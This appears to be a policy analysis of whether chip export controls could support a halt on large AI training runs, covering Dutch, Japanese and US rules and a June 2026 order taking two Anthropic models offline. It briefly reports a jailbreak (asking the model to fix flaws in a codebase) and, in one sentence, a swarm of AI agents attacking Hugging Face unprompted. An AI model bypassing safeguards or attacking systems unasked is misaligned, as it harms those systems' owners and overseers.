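Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, had given parliament three aims that March: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Reinette Klever, a later trade minister, widened the rules in September 2024 and said she did so "for our security", as translated from tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which credits Reuters. She added that technological progress had made exports of chipmaking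 machines riskier.

A halt purpose could arguably fit under Article 9, because European courts have read "public security" to cover both internal and external threats. A minister who feared that an AI system could cause mass deaths could call that a threat to public security, but would have to connect an ASML machine to a model that someone might train years later on chips the machine had helped to make. A military use is easier to show, because SMIC already makes chips for Huawei. ASML could challenge a licence refusal, and no government seems to have tried the broader argument in court.

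Article 9 also covers only exports, so it gives the Dutch government no power to stop a company from training a model in a Dutch data centre. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses serious risks. But the Act regulates models on the European market, and a ban on training above a set size would need new legislation.

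Japan introduced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which allows export controls that protect international peace and security. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister at the time, said that Japan wanted to stop military use of advanced technology and was not targeting any particular country. The requirements apply to shipments to all countries, and Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not refuse licences by default.

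The Act also allows export restrictions that Japan needs to carry out a treaty. If Japan joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, the government could probably enforce the trade provisions under the Act. It would still need a new law to limit training inside Japan, for the same reason the Netherlands would.

Japan's other export powers are narrower. Its list of suspect foreign buyers covers only those connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. CSIS argues that the Netherlands and Japan could have moved sooner, because they eventually acted under laws they already had. Their delay may have come from poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will. Adding a halt purpose would mean overcoming the same reluctance, with a weaker legal case for controlling exports and no legal basis for stopping training at home.

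### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to give chip controls a wider purpose. Its AI Diffusion Framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips with few limits. The US would still normally deny export licenses for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries were each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

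Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. Approved cloud companies could build more, but no more than 7 per cent of their computing power could go to any one capped country. The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. These controls covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

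BIS's reasons for the rule went beyond rivalry with China. It said advanced AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and it wanted the most capable models to stay in secure data centres. Many people who favour a halt share those concerns. But BIS also wanted to protect American leadership, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to preserve the "decisive first-mover advantage" of the United States.

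The European Commission, Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. Ten EU countries were in the favoured group, while the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced the cap, even though goods move freely among all 27. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They objected to how countries were ranked and to limits on supply, but did not dispute that AI could be dangerous.

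When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, its stated reasons included the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in its second tier and the burden on American companies. Foreign protests were therefore at most part of the cause.

The protests are also poor evidence about the governments that matter most to a halt, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all among the 18 partners that the Diffusion Framework mostly left alone. They do show that friendly governments resent limits on what they may buy when nobody has accused them of helping China. A halt would apply to every country, so none could complain of being ranked below others, but it would also restrict those 18 partners.

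### What the Match Act would ask of allies

The Match Act, one of the three bills that leaders cleared for the defence package, would press allies to control chipmaking machines as strictly as the United States does. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' machines. It would use the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all depend on such technology.

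The Senate's original bill gave the allies 150 days, which the administration could extend by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Most reports in November still gave that deadline. But the House committee's version allowed 240 days and an extension of up to 60, as the Japanese export-compliance vendor TIMEWELL (2026) noted in October, and Hindustan Times gives eight months. The final text may contain either deadline.

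The bill would bar sales of a wider range of DUV machines to China. The first draft would also have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for repairs, software updates and other servicing at certain Chinese factories. The sponsors removed that requirement after companies objected, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, so ASML would have to apply for American permission but could receive it.

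These machines need constant servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without them. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for someone else. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. Chinese memory makers have also stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

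Zhang reports that ASML made 29.1 per cent of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent this year. IO+ gives 33 per cent for 2025, perhaps because it counts only new machines. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, warned that a full servicing ban under the stricter version of the bill could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. He has also argued that the restrictions would speed up China's work on rival machines.

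### How the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans have responded

The Dutch government mainly objects to American control over Dutch companies, which its foreign ministry called "unacceptable". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in quarrels between American allies, but Politico and Reuters have reported similar remarks. On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise".

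Sjoerdsma also objected that the United States still lets some advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* in Global Times, another Chinese state outlet. If the bill passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported him at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

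The Dutch government accepts controls on these machines. It extended its licence rules in 2023, 2024 and April 2025, each time roughly matching American policy. In 2024 Klever brought the licensing of two more ASML models back under Dutch law, after Washington had been deciding on those sales since 2023. The government prefers to judge sales case by case. The present dispute is therefore mostly about who decides and how much ASML loses.

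Japan has been quieter, and no Japanese minister appears to have attacked the Match Act in public. In June the trade ministry, METI (2026), expressed general concern about economic coercion that interferes with the "legitimate sovereign choices" of other governments, but it did not mention the bill. In 2024 Japan and the Netherlands objected to an American threat to apply the foreign direct product rule to their toolmakers, and the next round of restrictions left those companies out.

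Japan also has reason to fear China's response. Fortune (2024) reported that Beijing threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its chip controls. In 2026, China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan after the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about a possible war over Taiwan. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, responded that rules "targeting only Japan run counter to international trade practices", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*. Having made that objection, Japan would find it awkward to adopt controls that name China.

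South Korea's interests are mixed. Samsung and SK Hynix run memory factories in China, and tighter equipment rules would make those factories harder to modernise. The same rules would slow the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which could help the Korean companies keep their lead (고, 2026, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*). A halt would lack that offsetting benefit, because it would also threaten memory sales to American AI companies.

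### Whether a safety purpose would suit these governments better

These reactions suggest an argument for adding a halt purpose. The allies have had trouble with the American controls because those controls are openly meant to beat China. Dutch and Japanese ministers describe their rules as country-neutral, and the Wassenaar Arrangement commits its members to neutrality. A limit on dangerous training runs anywhere would fit that language much better than a plan to preserve an American lead.

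Such a limit would also answer Sjoerdsma's charge of a double standard, since American companies would have to obey it. China could hardly accuse the Netherlands of joining a blockade if China had signed the same agreement. Allied governments might even benefit. Akazawa admitted in October that Japan cannot yet compete with the United States and China in developing AI, according to United Daily News' *中國大陸稀土管制衝擊全球*. He expects Japan to do better in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that draw on its manufacturing experience. A country that does not train the largest models gives up little by agreeing not to, and the United States and China would stop pulling further ahead of it.

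This argument is strongest for an agreement that all the governments negotiate, and much weaker for a safety clause in an American export rule. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington would still decide which machines ASML may sell and service, and the Dutch objection would be the same whatever reason Washington gave. Chatham House warns that US-aligned states must be careful about relying on technology they do not control, and the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline is unlikely to have eased that worry.

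Lost sales are a further difficulty. ASML's losses from the Match Act would come from China, which provides about a fifth of its sales. Most of the rest depends on chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are expanding largely to meet demand for AI. A ban on large training runs would still let companies run existing models, which also takes many chips, but investors and ministers in The Hague, Seoul and Taipei would expect orders to fall. A country-neutral rule avoids offending China partly by spreading the losses across customers in every country.

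These governments' statements on AI safety since 2025 give the argument some support. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China joined a declaration calling for AI to be safe and trustworthy, among other aims. The United States declined to sign. Both China and the allies were therefore willing to endorse neutral language about safety, at least when it committed them to nothing. The declaration did not propose stopping any kind of training.

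Laws are better evidence of a government's position than declarations. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one of those risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models. Both laws treat the size of a training run as a sign of risk, as a halt would, but they allow the run to go ahead. Japan's May 2025 law mainly promotes AI and carries no penalties.

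In their AI laws, the allies already treat AI safety as a reason to regulate developers, but their export laws remain concerned with weapons and security. Chatham House, a think tank rather than a government, proposes limits on the computing power available for training, under arrangements shared by the United States and its partners. Even this proposal aims to constrain American adversaries.

The allies would find a separate treaty easier to accept than an added purpose because it would keep the halt apart from military security. The treaty could limit training, and each government could enforce the trade provisions under its own export law. Japan's 1949 Act already provides for this. The Netherlands could cite public security with more confidence if its parliament had ratified an agreement that treated large training runs as a danger.

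The allies would have more trouble using the controls for an unstated purpose. A member state that restricts exports under Article 9 must tell the European Commission and the other member states its precise reasons. If a Dutch government widened its list of machines partly to prepare for a halt, it would have to disclose that aim or omit a reason the law required it to give.

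## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two commercial AI models for 18 days. The order stopped people from using finished models but did not forbid training new ones. It is still the closest known case of a government using export controls to stop an AI system, and it prompted allied governments, legislators and AI companies to comment on the method.

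### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but let only selected customers use it, because it could beat human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June the company publicly released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block hacking requests. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

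Within three days officials wanted the model off the market. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company did not.

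At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, in any country, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

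Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In it he noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

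### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company as soon as the company receives it. BIS doesn't make the text of these letters public. Commerce has fairly regularly used them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). The June letter covered everyone in the world who was not an American citizen or lawful resident.

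Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said they don't have to approve an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). One department can therefore impose a control in an afternoon. A government trying to stop a training run might value that speed, since the run could finish before officials finished drafting an ordinary rule. But without a published standard, other developers can't tell what would bring them a letter.

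### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lawyers at first had to guess at the order's legal basis, and Just Security expected Commerce to be relying on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two other grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used it before, according to an expert cited by Reuters. The other is a BIS regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not use the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

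The military-intelligence regulation is a poor basis for an order that covered Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the regulation's use against every foreign person unprecedented. The emerging-technology section is broader, but Congress attached an interagency and public-notice process to it, which Commerce does not seem to have followed.

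It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing suggests that this is not an export, and in 2016 the agency explained that potential access alone does not release a technology.

Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But engineers can also work back from a finished program to its source code, and BIS does not treat that as a reason to control the release of finished programs to foreigners in the United States. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought a different theory arguable, under which individual answers are controlled technology if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. However, the letter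 named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so Commerce can use it again.

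The order had a firmer basis where it applied to Anthropic's own staff. BIS treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and an employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. This matters for a halt because export law otherwise does little to restrict training inside the United States. By controlling the weights, officials could bar foreign researchers from a model while the company was still developing it. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) compares keeping the June order in place to telling Anthropic to stop developing new models. But American staff could continue working, so barring foreign researchers would slow a training run without prohibiting it.

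### The security case and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the government had to strengthen its own defences before anyone could unlock the models, and that doing so might take a few weeks. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

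Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company understood the bypass technique to consist of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The company argued that holding every developer to the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

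Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and was "not based on a phone call". He referred the committee to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models. Lutnick cited significant progress in his second letter, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

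Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay proposing such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. So the company that lost most from the order accepted that a government may stop a release. But it had reason to sound cooperative while officials were deciding what would happen to its main product, and a power to block a release on known criteria is much more limited than a ban on training.

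### Allied governments wanted access restored

European officials complained mainly of discrimination. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, agreed that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported.

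Others drew a lesson about depending on American technology. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify, according to Gillies and Ma (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that "access to AI capabilities is crucial", according to Q Radio's *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model British hospitals were piloting. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* also quotes Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, who said the United States held a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was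 willing to use it. Foreign buyers of American chips also worry that their hardware could be disabled remotely.

Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, took the unusual position that "Europe is better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. At the G7 summit of wealthy democracies that week, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries access to the best American models, and Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*. Macron also urged the group to regulate advanced AI together.

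In June, most of these governments asked for more access to powerful models, and a halt would not give them that even if it applied equally to every country. Officials who had just promised voters a home-grown alternative to Anthropic would also have trouble accepting a limit on training one.

### Legislators and companies objected to the method

On 18 June four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. They wanted a policy that would protect national security and preserve American leadership in AI, and they did not say the government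 should never restrict a model.

The July hearing was similar. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. BIS wanted $301 million, up from $122 million. These complaints could spread to chip controls, because BIS uses the same kind of letter for chips.

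Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside that system. The threat of another letter had put some pressure on developers to take part.

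OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying that it had limited the release at the government's request, as a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. No export order required the limit, and OpenAI might have accepted it under the June system anyway, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. Axios reported that OpenAI also said the reviews it had undergone were unsustainable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 summit that countries needed an international forum to draw up limits for AI.

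More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the order because defenders were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. Nvidia's chip business was not at stake in this dispute, so the signatures are weak evidence of the company's view of chip controls.

Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," said the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the point more mildly in *Who pulls the plug*, noting that Anthropic had called the model too powerful to release and then released it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who thought the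 order "cartoonish", speculated that people who fear AI could destroy humanity might welcome it for slowing development. If many of them had celebrated, opponents of the chip controls would have had better evidence for the "doomer" charge than Nvidia had in 2025.

### Whether chip controls lost support afterwards

No sponsor appears to have turned against a chip bill because of Commerce's order against Anthropic. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act had cleared their House committee before June, and both were still in the Senate's defence bill in late September, so the order evidently did not lead senators to drop them. This is better evidence of the order's effect than the leaders' decision in December, which came after the Nvidia scandal. At the July hearing Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, complained that BIS was doing too little, particularly about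 chipmaking equipment.

The Remote Access Security Act was the bill most likely to lose support after the order, since it would give Commerce clear authority over the kind of access that Lutnick had just cut off. But the Senate had not acted on it in the five months before the order, and leaders later accepted the AI Overwatch Act's own limits on remote use.

Allied governments also said much the same about American export controls before and after the order. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (Newman, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, responded to the order by calling Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. She had said the same about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that the allies were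 familiar with chip controls but unsettled by the novelty of controlling a model. The Dutch government's reported objections to the Match Act in November were about ASML and chip sales, not AI models.

Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thinks the allies could use their place in the chip supply chain to discourage orders like this one, which would make their cooperation on chips a bargaining tool. No government is known to have tried this.

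Company lobbying also continued much as before. Nvidia's spending in Washington up to August was roughly in line with the previous year's, and in July and September the company repeated objections to losing sales that it had made long before June. Neither Nvidia nor AMD seems to have argued in public that the Anthropic order showed how BIS abuses broad powers, though a lobbyist against the chip bills could have made that argument.

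R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, an article from a free-market think tank, predicted that imposing a control without notice or published criteria "discredits export controls as a legitimate tool". By December, there was no visible sign of this for chip controls. The comparison is weak, however, because the order lasted less than three weeks and ended before most legislators had to take a position on it. Any quiet loss of trust among allied officials would also not appear in their public remarks.

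### How closely the order resembles a halt

The order probably drew a worse reaction than a well-prepared halt would have, because Anthropic's customers had no warning, the company had little warning beyond the failed request to pause, and allies lost access along with adversaries. A statute could set criteria and notice periods, and a treaty could treat every country alike, which would avoid many of the June complaints.

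Other features made the order easier to accept. Lutnick said it would keep a dangerous tool from Chinese and Russian spies, a reason that supporters of export controls already believed in. The sponsor of a halt would have to persuade the same people that a model could be too dangerous for Americans to build. The order also affected one company for 18 days, and customers could switch to GPT-5.5 for most tasks. A halt would affect every leading developer for much longer and would aim to prevent anyone from offering a stronger alternative.

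Anthropic's dispute with the administration also complicates the evidence. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the June order as vindication of the Pentagon's own break with Anthropic. Some of the order's defenders may have been glad to see Anthropic punished, and some critics may have objected more to the punishment than to the legal power behind it.

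The case partly supports leaving the chip controls as they are and relying on them for a later halt. An existing export law that doesn't mention stopping AI was enough to take a model away from its users within hours. But legislators immediately demanded the criteria for the order, and a customer sued. A government trying to halt training would have to answer the same questions about a much larger order, on weaker legal ground. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write a framework with real standards if Washington wants to switch models on and off, and Anthropic also asked for a statutory process. Either proposal would put the power to stop a model in a separate law, which legislators could vote on without reopening the chip controls.

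## Whether a safety purpose would bring in new supporters

Anthropic still supports export controls on chips, even though it lost two models to an export order in June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the controls can make AI safer as well as keep the United States ahead of China. If that argument caught on, a safety purpose might attract people who care little about rivalry with China, and they could replace some of the supporters a halt purpose would drive away. But Amodei doesn't want a halt, so people who agree with his argument may not agree with Barnett's.

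### Spending part of a lead on safety

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States and China were level in AI, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. Chip controls could avoid this, he said, by giving the United States a lead. With a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making sure their systems were safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the attempt "may be futile".

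A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred to rely partly on controls.

Shortly before the interview, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he had described a different use for the lead. Democracies would need better models than China's if they wanted to prevail, he wrote, and the controls were not a way to "duck the competition". If China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems would help to build smarter AI systems. Six months of safety work would delay that process. A country with a long enough lead could perhaps do both, but the essay doesn't suggest spending any of the lead on safety.

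By September 2026 he was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

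In the same essay, Amodei calls for tighter chip controls, asking policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he wants their lead to be "as large as possible". Chip controls therefore determine how long his slowdown could last.

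He added that pacing does not mean halting model training. The essay does include a full pause as the last of four levels of possible agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever decided that nobody could build AI safely.

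The lead is also much shorter than the two years Amodei imagined. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Spending a quarter of that lead on safety, as in his example, would give American companies about seven weeks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that stricter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, a quarter of which would be three to six months.

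A halt could easily last longer. Finke notes that Scher and colleagues would end their ban only once there was an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work. Nobody knows how long that would take, and no lead now expected would be long enough for a ten-year halt.

American companies might lose less of their lead than these figures imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present gap, if its companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy training methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing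 power would shrink the lead more but probably not eliminate it.

That estimate is about slower training and later releases. Under a complete halt in the United States, Chinese companies could catch up with the models that American companies had stopped at, but would then have to advance without anyone to follow. How fast they could do so is guesswork.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that safety rules would have too small an effect on the American lead to matter. It estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth one or two years. The rules it considers would let companies keep training, unlike a halt. It also argues that China plans to accept a lag of a year or two in models and win by putting AI into factories, drones and missiles sooner. If that is China's plan, a legislator like Mast, who backs chip controls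 because of what AI may do in war, would have little reason to give up months of the lead.

It is also unclear who would decide that the lead was big enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. Qian thinks this is because people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although electricity can't make up for missing chips. They also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

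If Qian is right, a longer lead would not persuade these people to use any of it to slow down, and "get ahead first" would become a permanent objection. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, reasoned this way when he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Amodei's argument doesn't need a new purpose in the export rules, because many of the rules' sponsors already want a longer lead. The argument gives people who worry about safety a reason to support the controls as they are, and it gives the sponsors a reason to tolerate some safety rules at home if they ever decide their lead is large enough.

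### Using the controls to get a joint pause

Some supporters of a pause see the controls as leverage over China. They argue that China would accept a limit on training only if continuing to train looked worse, and that a country short of chips can see it is losing the race. If the United States gave China equal computing power first, China would have less reason to agree. These supporters think Washington should lift the controls as part of an agreement, not before it, much as countries give up weapons under an arms treaty.

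Anthropic makes the milder claim that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It gives no example of a lead producing such an agreement.

An agreement also needs trust, and controls aimed at one country tend to reduce it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Global Times would probably have attacked most American plans, but Amodei made the accusation easy to make by asking China to cooperate in the same essay that asked Washington to cut off China's access to chips.

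Some people who take AI risk seriously have a similar worry. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial view of China is unlikely to end well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* more harshly criticizes an essay Amodei published in June, in which democracies cooperate and use export controls against autocracies.

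The New Indian Express column describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that formalizes the objection by modeling a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, or both may race. Both may also prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it.

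The columnist thinks that Amodei is planning for a laggard that sprints, and that he wants to stop it by withholding chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. This is a columnist's summary of a simple model, and real governments respond to more than its four quantities. Still, Amodei said something similar in 2025. He thought two rival powers would pause only if they had very strong evidence of danger, and told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

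Controls are also useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to lift them. Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". That pressures China without offering it anything for agreeing. A trade in which China accepted limits on training and regained access to chips would please some supporters of a pause, but it would also undo what Banks and Warren have worked for.

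China also has leverage because it can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in missiles, drones and other high-tech products. NDTV quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, as saying that Washington "has to tread carefully" because of this, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

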